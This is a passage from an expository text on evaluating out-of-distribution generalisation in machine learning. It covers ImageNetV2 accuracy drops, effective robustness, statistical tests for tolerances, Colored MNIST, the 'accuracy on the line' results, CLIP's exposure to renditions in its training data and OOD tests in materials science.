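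Every model did worse on the new set, usually by 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts: chance in drawing the new sample, earlier tuning of models to the old test set, and a difference between the two distributions. Chance could not explain the drop, since the 95% confidence interval with 10,000 images is at most ±1 point. Each additional point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas later models should have gained less on the new set if tuning were the main cause. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still account for about the same number of points in every model's drop, but they consider a difference in distribution the leading explanation.

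They also drew two test sets from the same pool of Flickr images using higher selection frequencies. Average accuracy changed by −11.8 points on the matched set, −3.2 on the second and +2.1 on the set of images that workers selected most often. All three sets contain new, reviewed images of the same categories. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average model fails on the first set and passes on the other two, so anyone claiming that it "works on new photographs from Flickr" needs to specify how the photographs were chosen.

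Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching itself went wrong. They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads each time. Those coins now have the same record as the trick coins but are still fair. Likewise, the Flickr pool contained more doubtful images than ImageNet, so a Flickr image with a high measured selection frequency was more likely to have got it by luck than an ImageNet image with the same frequency. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones.

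They then estimated how accurate models would be on the new set if its true selection frequencies matched those of the original. A simple adjustment reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.7 to 5.7 points, and correcting for the remaining noise brought their final estimate to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. If that estimate is right, about 8 of the 11.7 points come from images that people found harder to recognise as members of the category.

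Another possible explanation for the drop is that many photographs show several objects but only one answer is scored as correct. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models and found drops of roughly 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring. When they accepted any valid label, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. But the labels for the original and new test sets came from different annotation projects, which found more than one valid label for about 16% of the original images and 48% of the new ones. An earlier study of 1,000 images from each set had estimated 30.0% and 34.4%. The drops may therefore have shrunk partly because the new set was labelled more generously.

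Some benchmark labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the ImageNetV2 images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong. According to an independent human relabelling, 67% of them had the wrong label. A model that classified the mislabelled images correctly would lose accuracy, so a floor close to 100% would make no sense. However, correcting labels may not change overall accuracy much. When Guo rescored models on part of another benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.2.

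Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite evidence that people classify images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2 about equally well. This suggests that a model could too, and that any drop that remains after correcting the scoring is a weakness of the models. Engstrom and colleagues could still be right about the cause of the drop, because an image can be harder for models without being harder for a careful person. Whether a target counts as "harder", and how much of the drop we attribute to the model, therefore depends on whose performance we use to judge difficulty.

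### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues use ordinary models as the reference group. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the target, but it started ten points higher, and they want a measure on which the first counts as more robust. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the accuracy on the shifted set that we would expect from acc₁. They estimate β from models trained without any special effort to make them robust, since on many shifts the standard accuracy of such models predicts their shifted accuracy closely. They fit a straight line after applying the logit transformation, ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

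A training method can raise ρ by making a model worse. If a method turned model A into model C, effective robustness would rise from +3 to +12 points while accuracy at the target hospital fell from 81% to 66%. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness,

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

where f′ is the model with the intervention and f is the same model without it. Here τ is −15 points. They consider an intervention useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

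*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with an intervention meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. Some test conditions altered existing images, for example with blur, simulated snow or adversarial noise. Others used unaltered images from new sources, including ImageNetV2 and video frames.

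On new datasets such as ImageNetV2, the robustness interventions gave little or no benefit. More training data helped some models, but not much. One of the best, trained with 300 million additional images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 that the baseline predicted, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. Another model trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Success on altered images did not carry over to ImageNetV2 either. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with accuracy on corrupted images and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attacks.

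The video tests show why both measures are needed. Taori and colleagues scored models on their worst prediction in each group of neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person. On one such test, models trained to resist adversarial attacks averaged +6.7 points in effective robustness but −8.5 in relative robustness. They were less sensitive to small changes between frames, but on average they were less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary models.

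The finding that interventions rarely help has exceptions. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. The finding is therefore specific to the shifts tested.

The baseline also limits what effective robustness can show. A model exactly on the trend has ρ = 0 whether the trend predicts a loss of 2 points or 40. If later ordinary models all do better on the target at the same ID accuracy, an existing model's ρ will fall when measured against them, even though its predictions haven't changed. The trend also may not be a single line. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level,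 each additional point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so they had to fit the two ranges separately.

### When the in-distribution test set decides the result

Effective robustness assumes that acc₁ measures in-distribution accuracy for every model. That assumption fails when the models have different training data. Suppose we compare a model trained at the first hospital with one trained at the second, using a test set from the first. That test set is out of distribution for the second model, which will probably score lower on it. The baseline then predicts a low accuracy for the second model at a third hospital, and the model looks robust if it beats that prediction.

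*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows this with models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The models and their accuracy on the target, ImageNetV2, stayed the same while the ID test set changed. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust when that test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was drawn from YFCC.

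Their remedy is to use one ID test set for each training source and predict target accuracy from both scores, x and y:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b.

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from a regression over many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two sources. Effective robustness is again the actual target accuracy minus the predicted accuracy.

Most of the apparent advantages then shrank. Averaged over four target sets, the effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points. For models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, it fell from 5.96 to 0.00. Shi and colleagues had fitted the baseline partly to these models, which makes small values less surprising, but they also tested models they had left out of the fit. For downloaded LAION models, effective robustness fell from 22.59 to 1.30 points. Some models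 kept a larger advantage, including a group made by averaging a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, which kept 4.68 points.

This remedy requires knowing what every model was trained on, so it does not directly apply to models with private training data, as Shi and colleagues point out. It also assumes that the ID test sets resemble each other more than they resemble the target. An absolute floor avoids both problems because it needs no ID test set.

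Simple measures remain common. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists OOD accuracy, the gap between ID and OOD performance, and the drop in accuracy or F1 among the metrics in use. Other recent work reports two numbers so that a small gap cannot hide poor performance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (2025) uses two measures to compare training conditions across 40 models. The first adds up the gains in ID and OOD accuracy, and the second tracks how far the models are from equal accuracy on both. Moving from model A to model C would improve the second measure but lower the first by 35 points. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which covers predicting the paths of vehicles and pedestrians, criticises reporting results separately for each shift and proposes scoring models for both quality and stability across shifts.

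### Showing that a drop is small enough

The figures of 90% and 81% come from samples, so the true drop may not be 9 points. With n independent images from each hospital, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.19)/n) = √(0.2439/n).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. To make that at most 2 points, we need

n ≥ 0.2439 × (1.96/0.02)² ≈ 2,340

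images from each hospital. The interval then runs from about 7 to 11 points. A floor requires fewer, because only the target accuracy is uncertain: about 1,480 images would determine the 81% to within 2 points.

With only 100 images from each hospital, the interval for the drop runs from about −1 to 19 points. It includes zero, so a developer could truthfully report "no significant drop", but the data are also compatible with a drop of 18 points. A small test makes such a report easier to obtain, so the report cannot support a claim that the model generalises.

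To show that the drop is below the tolerance, the developer has to start by assuming that it is at least as large as the tolerance, then use the data to reject that assumption. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, or an equivalence test when a large change in either direction would count as failure. For non-inferiority at the usual 5% level, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, which is 1.645 standard errors above the measured drop, must be below the tolerance.

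With 2,340 images from each hospital, this upper limit is about 10.7 points. The test therefore supports a tolerance of 12 points but not 10, even though the measured drop is only 9. If the measured drop stays at 9, the developer needs about 6,600 images from each hospital to lower the limit to 10. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true drop is 9, the developer would need about 15,100. A small hospital may not have that many images, and would then have to accept a higher tolerance or leave the claim unproven.

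A statistically significant drop can also be small enough to accept. With 50,000 images from each source, a fall from 90% to 89.5% is statistically significant but well within a tolerance of 2 points.

None of these intervals covers uncertainty about which distribution is the target. Each of the three test sets that Recht and colleagues drew from Flickr gives a precise estimate of accuracy on its own kind of image, but average accuracy is 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest. Adding more images of the same kind to each set would not reduce that difference.

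### Who can set the tolerance

The hospital that will use the model can judge what drop in performance is acceptable better than the model's developer can, because the hospital knows what happens after a wrong diagnosis and how well its current method works.

Suppose radiologists at the target hospital are right 88% of the time, replacing their first reading with the model would save £16 per patient, and each additional error costs £200. The saving covers up to 16/200 = 0.08 additional errors per patient, or 8 per 100. The model must therefore be at least 80% accurate, which allows A to drop up to 10 points from its accuracy at home. If each error costs £400, the minimum rises to 84%, which even the best available model does not reach. If the radiologists are right only 78% of the time, A is more accurate than they are, despite its 9-point drop.

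This calculation counts all errors equally, although a missed pneumonia is usually worse than a false alarm. It also counts all patients equally, so an overall accuracy of 81% could mean 85% for the four-fifths of patients who can stand and 65% for those X-rayed in bed. Yu and colleagues report that benchmarks built around imbalanced groups focus on worst-group performance, while those for domain generalisation focus on average performance. Anyone setting a tolerance has to specify which of the two it limits.

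The hospital also has a conflict of interest, since it keeps the £16 while the patient bears much of the harm from a mistake. That is a reason for patients' representatives or a regulator to help set the floor. If the developer publishes the model's accuracy on the target with a confidence interval, each hospital can apply its own floor. Whoever sets the tolerance should do so before seeing the results, because a developer who has just measured a drop of 9 points will find it easy to argue for a tolerance of 10.

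## Must the model also do well on data like its training data?

A hospital that has set a minimum accuracy for its own patients may not care how a model performs at the hospital that supplied the training data. Other people would not say that a model generalises if it does badly there. Researchers use three rules for deciding whether a model generalises, and these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

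Under a target-only rule, in-distribution (ID) performance doesn't count. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) defines its goal this way, as finding the function with the lowest expected loss on an unseen test domain that differs from every training domain. Under an ID-floor rule, the model must first reach a certain level on fresh data from the training distribution, and only then is its performance on the target worth examining. A joint rule combines both results in one score. The score could be the lower of the two accuracies, or a weighted average such as

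w × (ID accuracy) + (1 − w) × (target accuracy),

where w is between 0 and 1.

### A precondition outside the formula

Freiesleben and Grote favour requiring a minimum level of ID performance, calling ID generalisation a "necessary, though not sufficient condition for robustness". It is not sufficient because a model can do well on ID data and poorly elsewhere, like the X-ray model with 92% accuracy at its home hospital and only 61% at the third hospital. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that even the model with the lowest possible risk on the training distribution can be nearly perfect there and fail on another distribution.

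Freiesleben and Grote argue that analysing a model's robustness is meaningful only once the model generalises well enough in-distribution, to data like its training data. If it does badly on such data, they write, "robustness is the least of its problems". Robustness is relative to the model's initial state, and a model that fits its training data poorly will most likely do poorly after a shift too.

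This is a good reason not to waste time on a model with poor ID generalisation, but it doesn't show that such a model cannot be robust. Their formula does not require ID generalisation, so it is necessary only if we add it as a separate condition.

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

Suppose a classifier labels every X-ray "pneumonia". If half the patients at every hospital have pneumonia, its accuracy is 50% everywhere, whichever scanner is used. It therefore passes any test based on a drop in accuracy, even with a tolerance of 0.

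Its accuracy does change if pneumonia becomes rarer. But balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of sick patients it gets right, which is always 100%, and the share of healthy patients it gets right, which is always 0%. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 50% at any hospital with both kinds of patient.

An ID floor of 60% excludes this classifier when the classes are balanced, but a floor on plain accuracy may not exclude it when they are unbalanced. If 90% of patients are healthy, a classifier that always answers "healthy" is 90% accurate. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies text classifiers, warns that accuracy may not be sensitive enough when classes are unbalanced, and adds macro F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores. The "healthy" classifier has an F1 of about 0.95 for healthy patients and 0 for sick ones, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

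### Does a floor on the target make the ID floor redundant?

A floor on target performance also excludes the constant classifier. If the classes are balanced and the floor is 80%, the classifier fails regardless of its ID accuracy. A claim that already sets a suitable target floor therefore doesn't need the ID floor, which is needed to fix a test that measures only the drop in performance.

An ID floor and a limit on the drop together imply a target floor. If a model must have at least 90% ID accuracy and may lose at most 10 points, its target accuracy is at least 80%. But the combination is stricter than a target floor of 80%. A model that scores 85% at both hospitals fails, as does one that falls from 99% to 88%, while one that falls from 90% to 80% passes. Someone who will use the model only at the target hospital would prefer either of the models that fail to the one that passes.

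ID performance still matters for two reasons. If the home hospital may go on using the model, the claim should cover that hospital too, with its own floor. ID accuracy can also help check the target test. If a model scores 60% at home and 85% on 100 images from elsewhere, the sample may be unusually easy or the labels may be wrong. The difference should be investigated, but if the 85% is confirmed, the model works at the new hospital.

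### Colored MNIST

Requiring high ID accuracy can exclude the model that developers want. The best-known example is Colored MNIST, the set of coloured digits mentioned earlier, which Arjovsky and three colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper on invariant risk minimisation. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. A model that reads every digit perfectly therefore matches the labels only 75% of the time.

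Each digit is also red or green. The colour matches the label for 90% of the images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. If the two training environments are the same size, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the training images and shape for 75%. When colour and shape indicate different labels, colour is correct about two-thirds of the time, so the most accurate rule on the training distribution uses colour alone.

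The table compares four rules, assuming that the two classes are equally common.

| Rule | ID accuracy | Test accuracy | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 85% | 10% | 10% |
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Do the opposite of colour | 15% | 90% | 15% |
| Always answer "0 to 4" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With an ID floor of 80%, the colour rule passes and the shape rule, which the designers want, fails. Because of the noise, no model can exceed 75% ID accuracy without following colour for some of the images where colour and shape disagree, and each point of ID accuracy gained this way lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points. A model with 80% ID accuracy can therefore reach at most 42.5% on the test.

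Judging models only on the target also has a problem here. If the test environment is the only target, the best of the four rules is to predict the opposite of what colour indicates. Nothing in the training data supports this rule, and few people would call its success on the target generalisation. An ID floor of 70% would exclude it and keep the shape rule, as would adding a second target where colour agrees with the label.

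With a joint rule, the result depends on how we combine the two accuracies. The shape rule scores higher if we take the lower of the two accuracies or their plain average. If we take a weighted average, the colour rule scores higher once w, the weight on training-distribution accuracy, exceeds 65/75, or about 0.87. A weight that high would make sense if more than 87% of the images the model will be used on come from the training distribution.

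Ordinary training tends to learn the colour rule, which has the lowest average error on the training data. Invariant risk minimisation should instead learn the shape rule, with in-distribution accuracy 10 points lower, because shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training environments, while colour agrees 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other.

Invariant risk minimisation can do worse than ordinary training. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which used 5,000 images from each training environment, ordinary training reached 27.2% test accuracy and invariant risk minimisation scored lower. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the invariance that the method enforces and the way the data arise, since the label determines the colour and not the reverse. The paper's own method had the highest test accuracy, 45.2%. If the two classes were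 balanced, a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 50%, higher than all three methods.

A better ID score may even be a warning sign. In Fokoué's colour simulation, as colour agreed with the label more often in training, the ordinary model's training accuracy rose and its test accuracy fell. *OoD-Bench* (2021) similarly reports that when such correlations differ between environments, very high training accuracy often goes with low accuracy in new environments.

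Lowering the ID floor for Colored MNIST from 80% to 70% would let the shape rule pass, but to choose 70%, developers would have to know that the stable features allow only 75%. They often cannot learn this from the training data. Zhao points out that if a shortcut has the same correlation with the label in every training environment, nothing in the data shows that it is unstable. More environments help only if they differ in the right way. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), adding an environment where colour agreed with the label 70% of the time left the worst accuracy across environments far below the median. The two were much closer when the added environment reversed the relation between colour and label.

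A better objection is that Colored MNIST is artificial. Its designers chose the noise and reversed the correlation that ordinary models rely on, and real shifts may be milder.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that they often are. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on the first, measured their accuracy on both, and plotted one accuracy against the other on probit scales, which are similar to the logit scale described earlier. The study covered more than 3,000 models and 100,000 evaluations. On most pairs, the models lay close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled target accuracy that the line accounts for.

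| Training data and target | Number of models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and a re-collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images and later ones, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs and new camera locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

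Simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, fell on the same line as deep networks. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, extends the finding to more than 60 shifts in images and language. Miller reports testing more than 100,000 models, probably because the count includes versions saved during training. Miller concludes that accuracy figures are brittle but that the ranking of models often stays the same under a shift. Language models that do better in-distribution also tend to do better on other data, so Boglioni and colleagues removed the effect of in-distribution performance before comparing targets.

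Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. The inputs with each label form a round Gaussian cloud, centred at μ for one label and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier whose weights form a vector θ of length 1 has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, then moves the centres by β in a random direction Δ. Accuracy on the target is then

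Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ)/(γσ)).

In high dimensions, a random direction Δ is almost perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is close to 0. On the probit scale, target accuracy is therefore approximately α/γ times ID accuracy. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% ID accuracy gets about 87.5% on the target, and one with 80% gets about 72%.

This explanation works only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. Colored MNIST resembles this case, because its designers knew which feature ordinary models would use.

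The study also found exceptions with no adversary. One was CIFAR-10 with random noise added independently to each pixel, where R² was only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as the theory predicts. Another was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals used to test tumour detection. Models with 95% ID accuracy had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at a hospital not in the training data. This result is more relevant than the CIFAR-10 one to someone buying an X-ray model.

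### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower target accuracy

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel and colleagues looked for the same relation in 172 pairs of datasets, using models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) summarises their results. On some pairs, ID and target accuracy rose together. On others, models with similar ID accuracy differed widely on the target, every model did badly on the target, or there was no clear trend. Wenzel and colleagues reported no case in which models with higher ID accuracy did worse on the target, and advised practitioners who want robustness to focus on reducing ID error.

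Teney and colleagues found such cases, starting with Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the training data, which gave 1,000 ordinary models. They made another 24,000 with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and pushes them to rely on different features. For nearly all of the ten networks, the ordinary models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. Among the more varied models, target accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy at first and then fell.

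They also showed how a study could miss this. When they kept only the ordinary models with ten passes of training and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different target accuracy, as in the earlier study. Keeping only the models with the best ID accuracy creates the same problem, so selecting models by a minimum ID accuracy can hide evidence against requiring one. One later benchmark study reported no correlation, but all the methods it compared had 98–99% ID accuracy.

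Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, where the background of a photograph can mislead a model about the bird. They also proved, for a simple linear model, that adding an unstable feature can reduce ID loss but increase target loss, as in the two-predictor example above. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

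These results do not show that the trade-off is common, and Teney and colleagues say its frequency is hard to estimate. On Camelyon17, the ordinary models also differed little in ID accuracy. The trade-off is not inevitable either, because methods that build in more knowledge of the task have beaten both the best ID accuracy and the best target accuracy in their experiments.

The trade-off also appears in models that take both images and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two such models, versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on varying mixtures of ordinary examples and examples with misleading cues. As the share of misleading examples grew, both models did worse on ordinary examples but better on types of misleading cue that were not in the fine-tuning data. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often users will supply each kind of example.

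### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed for new environments on seven datasets. When carefully implemented, ordinary training matched or beat the best results. Together with the straight lines, this suggests that developers should simply improve ID accuracy.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, give another explanation. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They audited leading benchmarks and found that most show accuracy on the line. They conclude that these benchmarks do not contain the harmful shifts they are supposed to test,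 so models trained in the ordinary way do well on them even if they have learned shortcuts.

A benchmark's average score can also hide the effect of harmful shifts. Suppose that 80% of the target images are typical and 20% have a misleading background. One model scores 85% on the typical images and 60% on the misleading ones, and a second scores 95% and 40%. The second model, which is better on typical images, also scores higher overall (84% against 80%), although it is 20 points worse on the misleading ones. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, use an automated search to find subsets of benchmark data where the usual positive correlation does not hold. A search through enough subsets would find some exceptions by chance, so it matters that the images in the subsets they report share a recognisable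 meaning.

These two papers weaken the argument that spurious features rarely do harm because ID and OOD accuracy rise together on benchmarks. They do not show that harmful shifts are common outside benchmarks. A benchmark without such shifts is unsuitable for testing whether a model relies on shortcuts, but it could still be a fair test of a model for a hospital whose data differ from the training data in the same mild way.

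Larger training sets may not remove the problem. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Teney and colleagues explain that if an object appears mostly against one background, collecting more images from the same source will preserve that imbalance.

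### Why a correlation cannot settle the definition

ID accuracy predicts target accuracy on some datasets but not on others. This empirical finding doesn't settle whether success should require high ID accuracy, which depends on what the claim means. A school exam may predict who will do well in a job, but a poor exam result doesn't mean that someone who does the job well has failed at it.

The better ID accuracy predicts target accuracy, the less there is to gain from requiring a minimum for both. If the correlation were perfect and positive, every minimum target accuracy would correspond to a minimum ID accuracy met by exactly the same models, so adding that ID minimum to the claim would make no difference. It makes a difference only when the correlation is imperfect, and then it can reject a model that works on the target.

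A strong correlation doesn't show that performance on the target is acceptable either, so someone still has to decide that separately. On ImageNetV2, the linear fit has an R² of 0.996, yet most models lose more than ten percentage points of accuracy.

Predicting target accuracy is useful only when there is no reliable way to measure it directly. A developer without labelled images from a new hospital could fit a line to results from other hospitals and use it to estimate accuracy at the new one. The estimate depends on the same line holding at the new hospital, and on Camelyon17 it would have been almost useless.

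A weak or negative correlation doesn't settle the definition either, because the home hospital may still need the model. Suppose a claim about Colored MNIST requires 80% accuracy on both the training and test distributions. No single model can achieve this. The developers could supply one model that predicts the label from colour and another that reverses those predictions. Each would reach 80% on the distribution where it is used, but neither would generalise from one distribution to the other.

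## Do actual out-of-distribution tests support the claims drawn from them?

When people report a benchmark score as evidence of OOD generalisation, the test set becomes the target distribution by default, the benchmark's metric becomes the performance measure, and the best earlier score often takes the place of a tolerance. Even if the score is accurate, whether it supports a wider claim depends on how the test data relate to the training data and to the data the model is later used on. People who use benchmarks often know little about either relationship.

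### Sketches in the training data

Image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs do badly on drawings, so researchers built test sets of sketches, paintings and other renditions, such as ImageNet-R, to measure OOD generalisation. CLIP, a model that learns to match web images with their captions, later did much better on these tests. It classifies a picture by choosing the category name that fits it best. Many researchers took its scores as a sign that it generalises out of distribution, but the web is full of drawings, as Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) point out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*.

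A training set has sample contamination if it contains the test images or near copies of them, and domain contamination if it contains other images of the same kind, such as a pencil sketch of a different dog. An earlier study had removed the near copies from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well on renditions. But at least 6.4% of the 187 million images left in that training set were renditions.

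Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted to find out what CLIP learns when its training data contains no renditions, such as drawings. They started with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, in a version that had about 200 million images after near duplicates were removed. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture, which photographs preserve in fine detail and drawings flatten or simplify. They used most of the labels to train classifiers that sorted the whole collection, and set the confidence thresholds so that 98% of the validation images classified as natural or rendition were classified correctly. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and they set the rest aside. They also cleaned the test sets, because in several of them at least 5% of the images were renditions in a natural set or natural images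 in a rendition set.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| The same, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

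The model that had seen no renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on a random sample. The random sample is an imperfect comparison because it also contains many more ambiguous images, such as collages. In the second row, which is a better comparison, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and made little difference to accuracy on natural images.

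The gap between the natural-only model and the random-sample model was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore expect it to persist with larger training sets, although they didn't have enough natural images to check. The natural-only model learned something about drawings, since its 17.8% accuracy is well above chance for hundreds of categories. Models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

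CLIP's scores on sketches are still a reliable guide for someone who wants to use it to sort sketches. But they don't support the claim that CLIP will cope with other unfamiliar kinds of image, because we can no longer assume that it had never seen anything like the sketches.

### Domains that lie close together

In a typical domain generalisation benchmark, developers train a model on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and test it on another. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how unfamiliar the images from each domain are to a network trained on a different one. They found that domains from the same benchmark clustered together, and concluded that these domains are "not well-separated". The change between training and test may therefore be much smaller than the domain names suggest.

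For a harder test, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and evaluated it on 33 other datasets. They gave each dataset an OOD score by averaging two measures, one of how unfamiliar its images are and one of how unfamiliar its category names are. CLIP tended to do worse on datasets with higher scores (correlation −0.756). With the image measure alone, the correlation was only −0.099, so the distance between images was again a poor guide to performance.

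Son and colleagues also treat the strong correlation as confirmation that their score measures how far out of distribution a dataset is. This is questionable, because a dataset could be very unlike ImageNet and still be easy for CLIP. Researchers who judge a measure by how well it predicts failure will tend to reject one that correctly rates such a dataset as far out of distribution.

Retraining CLIP without certain domains takes a lot of compute, so they also tried to make the existing model forget DomainNet, a benchmark with images in several visual styles. They trained the model until it could hardly distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing its ordinary training on captioned images. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%. But accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so the procedure damaged more than the model's performance on DomainNet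 and is a less precise test than retraining on data without those domains.

### New elements, familiar materials

Materials scientists want models that can predict the properties of substances nobody has made yet. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests of models that predict formation energy, the change in energy when a compound forms from its elements. In each test, the researchers left one group of materials out of the training data, such as every compound containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and then tested the model on that group. They measured success mainly by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and can fall below 0 for bad ones.

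Most of the tests were easy. On one large database, a neural network called ALIGNN reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, and a much simpler model built from decision trees did so for 68%.

Li and colleagues examined how each model represents materials internally. They projected the representations onto a plane and estimated how densely the training materials surround each test material. They call a test set "statistically OOD" if the distribution of some attribute differs from the training data, and "representationally OOD" if its materials lie outside the region that the training materials cover. All their tests were statistically OOD, but many were not representationally OOD. For instance, earlier researchers had trained models on simpler structures and presented their success on structures with five or more elements as an emergent ability of deep learning. Li and colleagues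 found that 92% of those structures lay inside the covered region. When they left every material with an element from the fifth row of the periodic table out of the training data, 93% of the omitted materials lay inside it.

For oxygen, by contrast, 87% of the compounds in one database lay outside the covered region. ALIGNN's R² was close to 0 on those compounds and above 0.9 on the few inside the region.

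More training data also had opposite effects on the two kinds of test. In the largest database, Li and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 to 1 million materials. ALIGNN's error on left-out hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, while its error on ordinary held-out materials kept falling. On structures with five or more elements, more data reduced the error. A researcher who ran only one of these two OOD tests could therefore conclude that larger training sets improve OOD generalisation or that they harm it, depending on the test.

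Li and colleagues argue that most such tests measure only interpolation. The tests are still OOD by the usual definition, because the distribution of elements changed, and their results are useful to a chemist who wants predictions for magnesium compounds, since they show that the model mostly works for them. But the tests cannot support a claim about materials unlike anything in the training data. A model with a low R² can still be useful. ALIGNN systematically overestimated the formation energies of oxygen compounds, but in the first database its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, which is good enough for ranking candidates.

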